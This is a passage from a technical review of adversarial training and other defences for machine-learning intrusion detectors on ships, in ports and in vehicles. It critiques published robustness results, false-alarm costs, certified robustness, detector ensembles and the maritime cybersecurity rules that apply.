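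The inner attack takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can move a feature by only 0.1 from its random starting point, and many examples never reach the edge of the 0.3 budget. It also has no mask and no links between features. LARAR is meant to flag altered traffic during operation by checking whether V is too high, but V compares a record with its altered version, and a detector in operation receives only one of the two. The auxiliary classifiers and feature smoothing are reasonable additions to multi-step training, but an operator shouldn't adopt the adaptive weights in their present form.

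### Detectors trained only on normal traffic

All of these methods need labelled attacks, which ships and ports rarely have. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic has no attack records to alter. If the usual loop ran on its normal records instead, the inner step would alter them to be harder to rebuild, and the outer step would teach the autoencoder to rebuild the altered records. The detector would then accept a wider range of traffic as normal, which would make evasion easier.

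A better approach is to show the detector some altered attacks and train it to rebuild them badly. Researchers call the use of such examples outlier exposure. If s(x) is the anomaly score, a simple objective is to minimise

E over normal x of s(x) + μ · E over altered attacks x′ of max(0, t − s(x′))

where t is a target score above the alarm threshold and μ sets the importance of the second term. In the earlier autoencoder example, the attacker lowered a record's score from about 0.12 to 0.03, below the threshold of 0.05. With t set to 0.10, that record adds a penalty of about 0.07μ until training has pushed its score back up. The inner attack then looks for a new way to lower it.

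In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) applied outlier exposure to healthcare, where anomaly detectors protect another model from altered patient data. They found that training on every patient's data made attacks hard to distinguish from natural differences between people. ROAST selects patients who have more regular records and whom simulated attacks affect less, then trains the detector on their normal data and adversarial examples made from it. Recall rose by 16.2% on average against black-box attacks but only 3.9% against white-box ones.

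A ferry on a fixed route produces more regular data than a tug. Training a detector on the most regular vessels might make attacks on them stand out more, but it could cause constant false alarms on other vessels. The attack examples would have to come from simulations, such as the generated position drifts in recent AIS studies. Training on these examples also makes the detector more dependent on known attacks, because they influence which departures from normal it notices most. And if an altered attack is almost identical to normal traffic, raising its score will also raise the scores of similar benign traffic.

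Bunzel and Siwakoti leave the autoencoder unchanged and add a separate check for tampering. One version measures what share of the autoencoder's error lies in the timing fields, which are the only ones PANDA changes. For cameras, the share averaged about 0.04 in unaltered traffic and 0.32 in altered traffic, so a threshold of 0.16 separated them well. The other version is a small second autoencoder that reads only the timing of 235 packets at a time.

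Both checks flagged nearly all the altered traffic, but the test conditions favoured them. The first check read altered data straight from memory, before conversion into packets could spoil the attack. The second read saved packets, whose alterations had mostly stopped working, so the original detector would probably have caught many of them without help. The simulated attacker also didn't know either check existed and could have altered fields other than timing. To train against an attacker who does know, the inner step would have to lower both the autoencoder's score and the check's score.

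## How much protection does adversarial training give, and what does it cost?

Some of the best published results for adversarial training come from car data. In *An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks*, Li, Lin and Xiong (2020) trained a neural network to spot false data in recordings from a Kia Soul, then altered the recordings until the detector got almost everything wrong. They report that retraining brought accuracy back above 99%. This seems to be the experiment that Longari and colleagues cite for a fall in recall to 2% and a recovery to about 98%. Longari and colleagues describe the car's network as in-vehicle Ethernet, but Li and colleagues used CAN traffic and measured the drop in accuracy, not recall.

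The detector reads 20 signals, such as engine speed and torque, in ten-second windows. Li and colleagues put one second of random false values into half of their 1,894 windows, and the detector classified 99.47% of the test windows correctly. They then used full knowledge of the detector to attack it with the fast gradient sign method and a multi-step version called the basic iterative method (BIM). Accuracy fell to 1.58% under the first method and 0.53% under BIM, or about three and one correct answers in 190 windows. About half the test windows should have been normal, so accuracy could fall this low only if the researchers altered normal windows too, which an intruder would not do.

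In each round of retraining, Li and colleagues altered 200 randomly chosen windows and added the results to a stock. They then trained the detector on the 200 originals and 200 altered windows from the stock. Accuracy settled after about 60 rounds. But the retest used the same two attacks as the retraining. Also, a new ten-second window starts every second, so neighbouring windows share nine seconds of data. If Li and colleagues divided the windows at random, the training set contained near-copies of most test windows.

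### What happens when the attacker changes method

Five years later, members of the same group tested retrained detectors on attacks missing from the training data. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, used the same car recordings and a similar detector. They added DeepFool and their own variant of it. The table gives accuracy:

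| Altered windows used in training | Unaltered | Fast gradient | BIM | DeepFool | DeepFool variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Fast gradient | 97.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Fast gradient, hard examples only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| BIM, hard examples only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

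A developer who trained on BIM and retested with BIM would report 99.5% accuracy, but the DeepFool variant cuts the same detector's accuracy to 14.7%. The 59% average over the four attacks is also misleading because the attacker chooses the method, so the lowest figure in the row is the best guide to how much protection the training gives.

Retesting a detector with the same attack method used to train it overstates its robustness, because each method leaves its own pattern. For instance, training on fast gradient examples can teach a detector to recognise changes of equal size in every feature, while leaving it almost as easy to evade with other kinds of changes.

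To fix this, Dang and colleagues kept only hard examples, those for which the detector's confidence in the correct answer was below 0.5. Scores against DeepFool then rose above 93%, but the hard examples may not explain all of the gain, because the researchers also added small alterations of their own to the test windows to improve detection. DeepFool's examples lie just past the detector's decision boundary, so a small extra change can push them back. An attacker who expected this could move the examples a little further past the boundary.

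The other reason is that DeepFool has no fixed limit on how much it can change the window. It continues until the detector gives the wrong answer or the attack runs out of steps. Such an attack should nearly always succeed, since it could in principle turn the false window into a normal one. If it fails 99% of the time, the attack itself may have stopped working, for example because the detector's gradient had become too small to follow.

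Haroon and Ali also separated training attacks from test attacks. They trained their group of four models on three attack methods and tested it on the fast gradient sign method:

| Dataset | Unaltered records, before → after | Fast gradient, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 80% → 93% | 65% → 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 73% → 85% | 52% → 78% |
| CICIDS17 | 99.8% → 99.8% | 83% → 99.9% |

The gains are large, but two of the three training attacks are multi-step methods related to the test attack, so the detector had already been trained on something very similar. On UNSW-NB15 the F1 score after training was only 0.35, which suggests the models still did badly on the rarer kinds of traffic.

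The NSL-KDD results also look too high. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered records somewhat, but here accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. The paper's description suggests that Haroon and Ali made their adversarial examples from the test records, so the models would have trained on altered copies of the records they later had to classify. The models also classified altered records more accurately than unaltered ones (98.6% against 93%). The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to choose the direction of each alteration, so a model can learn to infer the label from the alteration, a clue that a real intruder is unlikely to leave.

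Other car research has found similar but less extreme results than Li and colleagues. Marchiori and Conti (2024) report in *CANEDERLI* that an adaptive form of adversarial training for CAN detectors did better than fine-tuning a finished detector, with F1 scores of up to 0.941.

### Recent results on computer-network traffic

The 2026 results on ordinary network traffic are more modest. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that retraining cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%. (This is a reduction of about 55%; the paper's stated reduction of 44% is roughly the share of successful attacks that remained.) Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose from 0.79 to 0.82. The retrained models had a separate label for adversarial records, so they learned to recognise tampering as well as attacks.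 The benefit varied with the attack.

The layer-wise method of Nasir and colleagues left more attacks undetected. They compared it with an ordinary network and an earlier form of adversarial training on UNSW-NB15:

| Model | Unaltered | Fast gradient | Projected gradient descent | Attack made on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
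| Layer-wise method | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks nearly quadrupled but stayed well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. However, the attacker had full knowledge and could alter every feature, so many of the altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. The gain over the earlier method was about four percentage points.

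The table may overstate the protection adversarial training gives against projected gradient descent. This attack should do at least as much damage as the one-step method. It did against the ordinary network, but it did slightly less against both adversarially trained networks. If the test used the same settings as the training, the attack's steps were too short to use the full budget. A longer attack would probably push the 33.2% lower.

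### What an adaptive attack adds

In an adaptive attack, the tester freezes the retrained detector and computes new adversarial examples against it, because retraining may have changed its weak points. If the defence includes a second check or added noise, the attack has to overcome that too. The tester then tries several methods, with many steps and different starting points, and counts a record as missed if any attempt succeeds.

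Suppose method A evades the detector on 20 of 100 attack records, and method B also evades it on 20. Each method alone leaves recall at 80%. If the two sets of records don't overlap, an attacker who can try both methods on a private copy of the detector gets 40 records through, and recall falls to 60%.

Two checks can reveal a weak test. Recall should fall as the attacker's perturbation budget grows, approaching zero when the attacker can change everything. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector should do at least as well as one using a surrogate model. If either pattern doesn't hold, the tester should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the detector.

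Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed budgets may understate what an adaptive attacker could do, but call this irrelevant because the two gradient methods they used produce broken packets. The broken packets are a good reason to distrust their examples, but an adaptive test is still needed because a capable attacker would look for changes that leave the packets intact.

A study of cost-aware training shows how a limited attack can make a defence look strong. Its title, *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training*, suggests that the attacks defeated the training, but they mostly failed. Nwokoye and colleagues tested detectors that learn continuously from traffic to and from connected devices. At the largest budget, these were the results for the two best designs:

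| Detector | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging, ordinary training | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Leveraging Bagging, adversarial training | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Streaming Random Patches, adversarial training | 99.3% | 98.5% |

Both designs combine many decision trees. The accuracy of three other adversarially trained designs fell by between 2.4 and 5.3 percentage points under attack.

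Once the attacker's budget allowed changes to a tenth of the features, raising it further had no effect. Nwokoye and colleagues attribute this to their attack's search method, which never combines changes that fail individually. Training used the same search, and the final test reused records the detectors had been trained on. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that cost-aware training would withstand a stronger attack, though the study doesn't show that anyone can evade detectors trained this way.

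### Can cheap, unrealistic examples protect against real attacks?

Valid adversarial examples take more work to produce than ones that ignore protocol rules. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether developers could train on the cheap kind and still gain protection. They tried this on text, on the traffic of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and on Windows malware. The table shows the share of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly:

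| Domain and test | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Text: news | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

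The text figures are for an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic training examples contained misspellings, while the realistic ones came from a different synonym attack.

Botnet detection is the closest of the three to intrusion detection in transport. There, training on easily generated, unrealistic examples protected the detector completely against the realistic attack, although none of the examples obeyed the rules that link traffic features. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both kinds of attack pushed the records in nearly the same direction and relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one also protected against the other. In malware detection, the realistic attack moved files in a different direction and much further, so training on small, unrealistic changes barely reduced its success. Raising the number of these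 malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

The Neris result is the most convincing of the three botnet tests. The Rbot detector performed poorly even on unaltered traffic. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign records, was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. The 100% figures cover only botnet records, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%.

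A transport operator can't assume that its network will resemble the botnet case. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest first training on a small number of unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, because they found no domain where adding more helped if a small number hadn't. For a crane network, the developer would build a few hundred realistic adversarial examples and keep them out of training. If training on the unrealistic examples doesn't improve recall on the held-out ones, the developer needs realistic examples for training as well as testing.

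Good protection against altered versions of known attacks is weak evidence of protection against new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested whether altered attacks could substitute for new ones by leaving a few attack families out of training. Altered attacks proved a poor substitute, because the same detectors caught them at rates 24 to 72 percentage points higher than they caught the unfamiliar families. A port that trains its detector against disguised password guessing shouldn't expect much extra protection against an intrusion method missing from its data.

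### A small rise in false alarms can cancel the benefit

Adversarial training often reduces accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points for Nwokoye and colleagues' two best designs and by 0.5 to 2.1 points for Dang and colleagues, while Nasir and colleagues found no loss. The botnet results were more mixed. For Virut, training on realistic examples reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.80 to 0.72. Walter and colleagues' retrained maritime camera model lost a little accuracy on ordinary images, and retraining gave much less protection against patches than sensor fusion did.

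On a busy network, however, a fraction of a percentage point can be a great many alarms. Suppose that a port's detector handles a million flows a day, of which ten are malicious, and has a recall of 95%:

| | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows caught per day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms per day | About 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.3% |
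| Time to check every alarm, at five minutes each | 84 hours | 251 hours |

A port with three analysts working eight hours each can check 288 alarms a day. If they pick alarms at random, they will find about 2.7 of the ten malicious flows at the lower false-alarm rate and 0.9 at the higher one. The same change lowers accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.7%, which would look negligible in a research paper.

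This can reverse the apparent benefit of adversarial training. Suppose that all ten malicious flows use evasion, and that training raises recall against them from 30% to 80% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Before training, the detector flags three of the ten among about 1,000 false alarms, and the analysts find 0.86 a day on average. After training, it flags eight among 3,000 false alarms, and the analysts find 0.77 a day, slightly fewer than before even though the detector is much harder to evade.

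If training instead raised recall to 60% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1%, the analysts would find 1.7 malicious flows a day, twice as many as before. A port should therefore decide how many alarms its team can check, set each detector's threshold to produce that number, and then compare their recall. Ranking alarms by score and grouping those from the same incident would help the team with either detector.

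A ship with no security staff can handle far fewer false alarms. At a million flows a day, someone on board would get one every 86 seconds at the lower rate and every 29 seconds at the higher rate. A small ship might produce only 10,000 flows a day, but it would still get 10 or 30 false alarms that nobody on board is trained to investigate. Limiting them to one a week would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 70,000, and therefore a very strict threshold. An adversarially trained detector would be useful only if it still caught more disguised attacks at that threshold.

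The car tests can't settle this because Dang and colleagues had roughly 95 normal windows in their test set, so one false alarm would mean a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

### Training once is cheap, but traffic keeps changing

Adversarial training adds a manageable amount of computation for a small intrusion detector, though more than some papers imply. Li and colleagues trained their original detector in about 83 seconds and suggest that a car's defences could update every two minutes. But altering their test windows took 9 seconds with the fast gradient sign method and 37 seconds with BIM. At those speeds, making the 20,000 altered windows for 100 rounds of retraining would take about 16 or 66 minutes, not including the retraining itself.

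Realistic adversarial examples can take much longer to make than unrealistic ones. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet test, a realistic example took 0.95 seconds and an unrealistic one 0.12 seconds. For malware, an unrealistic example took 0.002 seconds, but a realistic one took 45 seconds because software had to run each altered file to confirm that it still worked. Making 1,500 realistic malware examples would therefore take about 19 hours. For a ship or crane, the equivalent check would use a simulation or a test rig. Someone also has to specify which fields an attacker can change and how the other fields change in response, which requires knowledge of both the equipment and machine learning.

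The developer has to repeat adversarial training and testing whenever the detector needs an update. A new crane, a software upgrade or a different route can change normal network traffic enough to cause false alarms. If the operator retrains only on new, unaltered traffic, the detector may lose some of its resistance to evasion, so the developer has to generate new adversarial examples and repeat the robustness test. A company with 20 ships, each with its own detector and monthly updates, would need 240 training runs and 240 tests a year. It could do the computation ashore, but it would still have to collect traffic from each ship and send back the new model.

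Continuous learning would avoid these separate updates, but in Nwokoye and colleagues' study, the adversarially trained versions of the two best designs had lower and less steady accuracy than the ordinary versions as new traffic arrived. The 99.3% in the table above does not reflect this because it comes from testing the finished detectors on old records. Continuous learning also makes poisoning easier.

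### What a credible robustness test must report

Before paying for adversarial training, an operator should ask the developer for the following:

- **Recall and false alarms per day.** The report should give both for the ordinary and the retrained detector, on unaltered and altered attacks, with the thresholds set to produce the same number of false alarms.
- **Which records the tester altered.** For a test of evasion these should be attack records only. The report should state how many altered records were valid, and how the tester confirmed that they would still do harm.
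- **The attacks used in training and in testing.** At least one test method should work differently from those in training, and the tester should compute its examples against the final detector. Recall under the strongest combination of methods matters more than the average.
- **The attacker's knowledge and limits.** This includes access to the model, the number of queries, the features the attacker can change and the budget. A curve showing recall at several budgets is more useful than a single point.
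- **How the tester divided the data.** Test records should come from later days, other voyages or other vehicles, with no overlapping windows. Results for attack families missing from training belong in a separate column.
- **The number of attacks and repeated runs.** A detector that catches all of 95 independent attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, and overlapping windows make the uncertainty larger.
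- **The cost of the next update.** The developer should state how long retraining and retesting take, who has to do the work, and how recall changes if the operator skips a round.

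## Which other defences reduce the chance or the damage of a missed attack?

Adversarial training changes only how a detector classifies its input. An operator can also change what the detector reads, run several detectors together, or arrange the ship or terminal so that a missed attack does less harm.

### Features that are costly to alter

A detector is harder to evade if it relies less on traffic features that the attacker sets. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts features by who controls them. An attacker directly sets some, such as the destination port and the size of outgoing packets, but can change others, such as the overall flow rate, only through sustained behaviour. The remaining features, such as the number of bytes in a server's replies, depend on the other computer or the network. Attackers directly control 14 of the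 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018, a dataset of computer-network traffic, and 25 of the 82 in HIKARI-2021, which contains encrypted traffic.

Dropping the features an attacker can control also discards information, and the loss of accuracy in Kireev and colleagues' tests ranged from negligible to severe. On a port's control network, the most valuable features are readings from controllers that the intruder hasn't reached. Choosing a more robust type of model is less dependable, since an extra-trees model resisted some kinds of altered car messages but missed nearly all messages of other kinds.

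### Several detectors at once

Wolsing compared nine anomaly detectors on four industrial datasets, and none of the nine caught every attack in all four. One way to combine them is a weighted vote, which raises an alarm if

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉v₉ ≥ t

where each v is 1 if that detector raises an alarm and 0 if not, the w's are weights and t is a threshold. These are the results on SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment testbed with 36 attacks:

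| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector (GeCo) | 31 | 4 |
| Any of the nine | 33 | 152 |
| At least three | 29 | 41 |
| A majority | 17 | 14 |
| All nine | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted vote, tuned on these attacks | 31 | 4 |

The tuned vote did better on HAI, a dataset from another testbed, where it caught 46 of 50 attacks with no false alarms. GeCo alone caught 45, with eight false alarms. But an operator without recorded attacks can't tune the weights this way. Wolsing therefore tuned a vote on WADI, the water-distribution testbed, and applied it to SWaT, after filtering out some detectors' very short alarms. It caught 31 attacks with six false alarms, slightly worse than GeCo alone. When tuned on SWaT and applied to WADI, the vote caught 12 of 14 attacks with one false alarm, while GeCo caught 11 with none. Combining detectors therefore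 improved detection only a little over the best single detector, though an operator may not know in advance which detector is best.

Wolsing suggests that an attacker would find it harder to defeat several detectors together, but leaves this for future research. Erba's combination of detectors withstood every concealment attack in the tests, which is better evidence. Detectors that learn similar patterns from the same data can still fail together, since an attack built against one can also work against another.

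Tuned weights can also create a weakness. The SWaT vote had a threshold of 0.53 and gave GeCo a weight of 0.89, so GeCo could raise the alarm alone. But it gave another detector, PASAD, a weight of −0.70. An intruder who deliberately set off PASAD would lower the total from 0.89 to 0.19 and suppress the alarm. Allowing only positive weights would prevent this.

### A separate check for altered traffic

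Some systems look for signs that someone has altered a record, besides classifying it. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, run six classifiers and combine three signs into a suspicion score:

score = αH + βD + γA

H is the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined prediction, D is how much they disagree, and A is how far the record lies from ordinary benign traffic. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The system uses A to estimate which of two families of alteration is present, then recalculates the score with weights learned for that family. It also changes how much each classifier counts towards the final label.

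The table shows accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018:

| Test records | Ordinary six-model vote | Adversarially trained vote | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Five gradient-based attacks, average | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise added | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Every feature shifted slightly | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| All seven attacks, average | 80.9% | 80.3% | 84.8% |

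The overall gain comes entirely from the noise and shift attacks. Such small random noise did far more damage than carefully directed changes, which is odd and may be due to a scaling error. On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, AMDS scored 52.7% under attack and the ordinary vote 52.9%. Olukola and Rahimi set the tampering alarm to allow a 10% false-alarm rate. At a port with a million flows a day, that could mean 100,000 false alarms daily.

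AMDS was tested against two adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. It kept 94.4% accuracy under the stronger one, but the ordinary vote scored 95.8% without any check, so the attack was evidently too weak to test the defence. The check also flagged only 3.1% of the records altered in that attack.

A shortcut in the design probably explains the low rate. If the six classifiers are together more than 85% confident and don't disagree much, the system accepts their answer without calculating the suspicion score. With six models and seven classes, the disagreement formula can't reach the limit of 0.15, so only confidence matters. An attack that makes the classifiers confident in a wrong answer therefore bypasses the check. The shortcut didn't save time overall (a record took 0.20 milliseconds with it and 0.16 without it), so a developer could remove it.

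### Certified robustness

A defence that passes every test may still fail against an attack that nobody tried. Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the answer for a particular record. One method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any detector. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible guarantee for it and applied it to photographs. The procedure is:

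1. Make many copies of the record and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the detector on every copy and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often noisy copies produce that answer.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer within a radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Otherwise, give no answer.

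Li used 200 copies to estimate p, with a σ of 0.25 in the main tests. If the detector labels all 200 copies "attack", p is 0.966 and the radius is 0.456. If it labels only 180 that way, p is about 0.82 and the radius falls to 0.23. The radius applies to the total distance the record moves across all features. Moving 14 features by 0.05 each gives a distance of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, which is less than either radius, so neither record would change its label.

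The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, even one designed with full knowledge of the detector. It holds with a chosen statistical confidence, 99.9% in Li's tests. But a certified answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that changes within the radius won't alter it.

Standard smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature. This suits pixels better than traffic, where one feature may be a delay and another a packet count. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead learns how much noise each feature needs to bring the copies close to the detector's decision boundary, so each feature has its own radius. The method gave tighter guarantees than earlier ones on three systems: a malicious-traffic classifier, a detector of unfamiliar kinds of traffic, and the anomaly detector Kitsune. The Kitsune result is the most relevant to ships, which rarely have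 labelled attacks. However, BARS summarises robustness as the average radius, which can hide a weak feature. For example, radii of 0.40 and 0.02 average 0.21, but an attacker would target the second feature.

An attacker can also insert dummy packets, which is harder to model as noise added to existing values. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to attacks that combine dummy packets with padding and delays. It reports stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic-analysis models and two datasets.

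Li applied smoothing to two language models that read traffic features as text, adding noise only to the features an attacker directly controls. The models first had to be trained on noisy copies of the data. On CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021, they then correctly classified 55% to 100% of test records with a certified radius large enough to cover changes of 0.05 in every controllable feature. On RT-IoT2022, a dataset from connected devices, the two models correctly classified and certified only 4% and 10% of records, even at a smaller radius, because their answers were often wrong or unstable under noise. Doubling the number of noisy training copies raised these figures to 76% and 69%, but lowered one model's score on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%.

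Real traffic can easily fall outside these certificates. Switching a packet flag from 0 to 1 is a change of 1, more than twice the largest radius available at Li's main noise level. Sending extra packets also changes the flow rate, which Li's certificate doesn't cover because the attacker controls it only indirectly. Many transport detectors read a series of messages, and certificates for separate inputs don't carry over directly to models that use past data (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023, *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*). For example, a slow false drift in a ship's position alters many overlapping windows.

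Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed for each record. Li's procedure runs the language model 220 times, which works out at roughly ten seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A small neural network would be far faster, but a ship's detector would still need hundreds of times its usual computation.

### Measures that don't depend on the detector

Other measures can stop an attack, or limit the damage, even when the detector raises no alarm:

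| Measure | Evasion attacks it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Messages forged or altered by anyone without the right key | False readings from a hijacked device, and false satellite signals |
| Network separation | Attacks and test queries from outside the protected network | Intruders who find a forgotten connection, and radio attacks |
| Independent sensors | False data that contradicts another source | Forgeries that agree across every source compared |
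| Manual fallback | None, but it limits the damage | Anything that staff don't notice |

Authentication would defeat the concealment attacks that Erba and colleagues simulated, because their intruder replaced sensor readings in transit. It would also stop a thief from unlocking a car with forged CAN messages. Old equipment is the main obstacle. Wolsing notes that many industrial devices have little processing power and are hard to update. Adding authentication may mean shutting down the plant, replacing hardware and repeating acceptance tests. The extra data and processing can also delay messages that must arrive on time. Researchers have designed add-on devices that authenticate traffic between old machines, but hardly any are sold as ready-made products.

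AIS has even less room for change. According to *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a standard position report carries 168 bits of content in a 256-bit radio slot, and all ships in range share 4,500 slots a minute. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, so adding one would take at least two more slots per report. Only ships whose receivers could check the signature would benefit.

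Network separation is easier to add because it can leave the controllers unchanged. It also makes it harder for an attacker to record traffic for a surrogate model. But many older machines were built for isolated networks and connected later so that engineers could monitor them remotely, and cutting the connection ends that monitoring. A one-way link, like the one from the propulsion network on Visky's passenger ship, lets readings out without letting commands in. Separation can still fail. The Stuxnet malware reached the control systems of an Iranian nuclear facility that had no internet connection, and CyberOwl found a cargo system wrongly connected to a container ship's business network.

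Comparing independent sources can expose a forgery that looks normal in each source alone. Wolsing describes Chart-Diff, which lays a ship's radar picture over its digital chart and counts echoes where the chart shows no land. It raises an alarm when their share exceeds the highest level seen in normal operation. In simulations, it detected 84% of one group of stealthy changes, compared with 31% for a detector that only compared successive radar images. It detected 57% when the attacker hid the changes in the ship's manoeuvres, for instance by rotating the picture during a turn. It raised no false alarms in these tests.

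Chart-Diff caught only 2% of attacks that altered individual echoes, such as a nearby ship, and it has little to compare in open water. AIS could help check other ships, but Wolsing's attack software also forges the matching AIS data. The method in the maritime sensor-fusion study had a similar weakness, with large errors when several false contacts appeared together. Two sensors that send data over the same unprotected network aren't independent, because one intruder may be able to forge the data from both. On older ships, a comparison system may also have to decode each manufacturer's proprietary radar format.

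Manual fallback needs no compatible hardware, so old equipment doesn't delay it. If officers doubt the satellite position, they can steer by hand and check the ship's position against landmarks and water depth. Chart-Diff can help by highlighting suspicious echoes for them to compare with the view outside. But the crews Von Brock and colleagues interviewed tended to restore safe navigation before considering whether they were under attack, so drills should also assign someone to report and contain any attack.

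A terminal needs records that it can use without its main system. Suppose it copies its container list to an offline computer every hour, and its cranes make 200 moves an hour. After a failure, staff would trace at most about 200 moves instead of searching the whole yard. The same planning should cover suppliers' systems. Levy and colleagues report that ransomware forced the shutdown of DNV's ShipManager fleet software in 2023, affecting 1,000 vessels. Offline copies help less against smugglers who change cargo records, because a copy made after the change contains the same false entry. To find it, staff would need to keep older copies and compare them with newer ones.

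## Do any rules require detectors to be tested or trained against evasion?

As of December 2026, none of the main cybersecurity rules for ships and ports requires anyone to test or train a learned detector against evasion. These rules require or recommend monitoring and leave the choice of technology largely to the operator. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but the relevant duties don't apply yet and probably won't cover most intrusion detectors in transport.

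| Rule | Detection | Closest provision to an evasion test |
|---|---|---|
| US Coast Guard rule (2025) | Required on certain connections | Penetration test when the operator renews its security plan |
| Class requirements E26 and E27 | Network monitoring required, intrusion detector optional | Checks on any intrusion detector the ship carries |
| International Maritime Organization guidelines | Recommended | General assessment of cyber risk |
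| EU NIS2 directive | Required as part of incident handling | Duty to assess whether security measures work |

### The US Coast Guard rule

The rule took effect on 16 July 2025 and covers US-flagged vessels, port facilities and offshore installations that need a security plan. Foreign-flagged ships remain subject to international guidelines and the rules of the country where they are registered, according to The Maritime Executive's *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule*.

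The text in the Federal Register (2025) requires operators to separate business networks from operational technology and to log and monitor every connection between the two for suspicious activity. They must also monitor suppliers' remote connections to detect incidents. The requirements don't mention machine learning, so an operator can comply using only signature-based detection.

The rule's definition of a vulnerability covers any attribute of software that could help someone defeat a security control, which includes a weakness that lets small changes in traffic fool a detector. Operators must analyse their networks for vulnerabilities by 16 July 2027 and every year after that, so those that rely on learned detectors have good reason to consider evasion. But they must patch or compensate for vulnerabilities "without delay" only if attackers have already exploited them. There is no confirmed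 public case of an attacker computing adversarial examples against an intrusion detector, so this duty is unlikely to help against evasion.

The rule also requires a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the operator's systems. It links this test to renewing the security plan, which lasts five years from approval. The first plans are due by July 2027, so an operator whose plan the Coast Guard approves that month might not need a test until 2032. An operator that updated its detector monthly could use about 60 versions in that time. The rule doesn't require the testers to try to evade the detector either.

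The U.S. Coast Guard published further guidance on the required assessments in June 2026, and Myers (2026), in *Washington Waves*, reports more cybersecurity guidance in October. Guidance can explain how to comply with the rule, but it can't create a new legal duty to test for evasion.

### Class requirements for new ships

Classification societies inspect ships and set technical standards for them. Their international association, IACS, has issued two sets of cybersecurity requirements. E26 covers the ship as a whole, and E27 covers individual onboard systems (Tierney, 2024, *IACS UR E26 and E27 guidance*).

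The current version of E26, IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (2022), is from November 2023. It applies to passenger ships and to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, if the owner signed the construction contract on or after 1 July 2024. It can serve as voluntary guidance for older ships.

E26 requires continuous monitoring of the networks that connect systems such as steering, propulsion and navigation. Before delivery, the shipyard must show that a disconnected cable and abnormally heavy traffic each set off an alarm, and that the equipment responds safely to a flood of messages. These checks would not catch a slow drift in a ship's reported position, because the drift changes the numbers inside the messages but not the amount of traffic.

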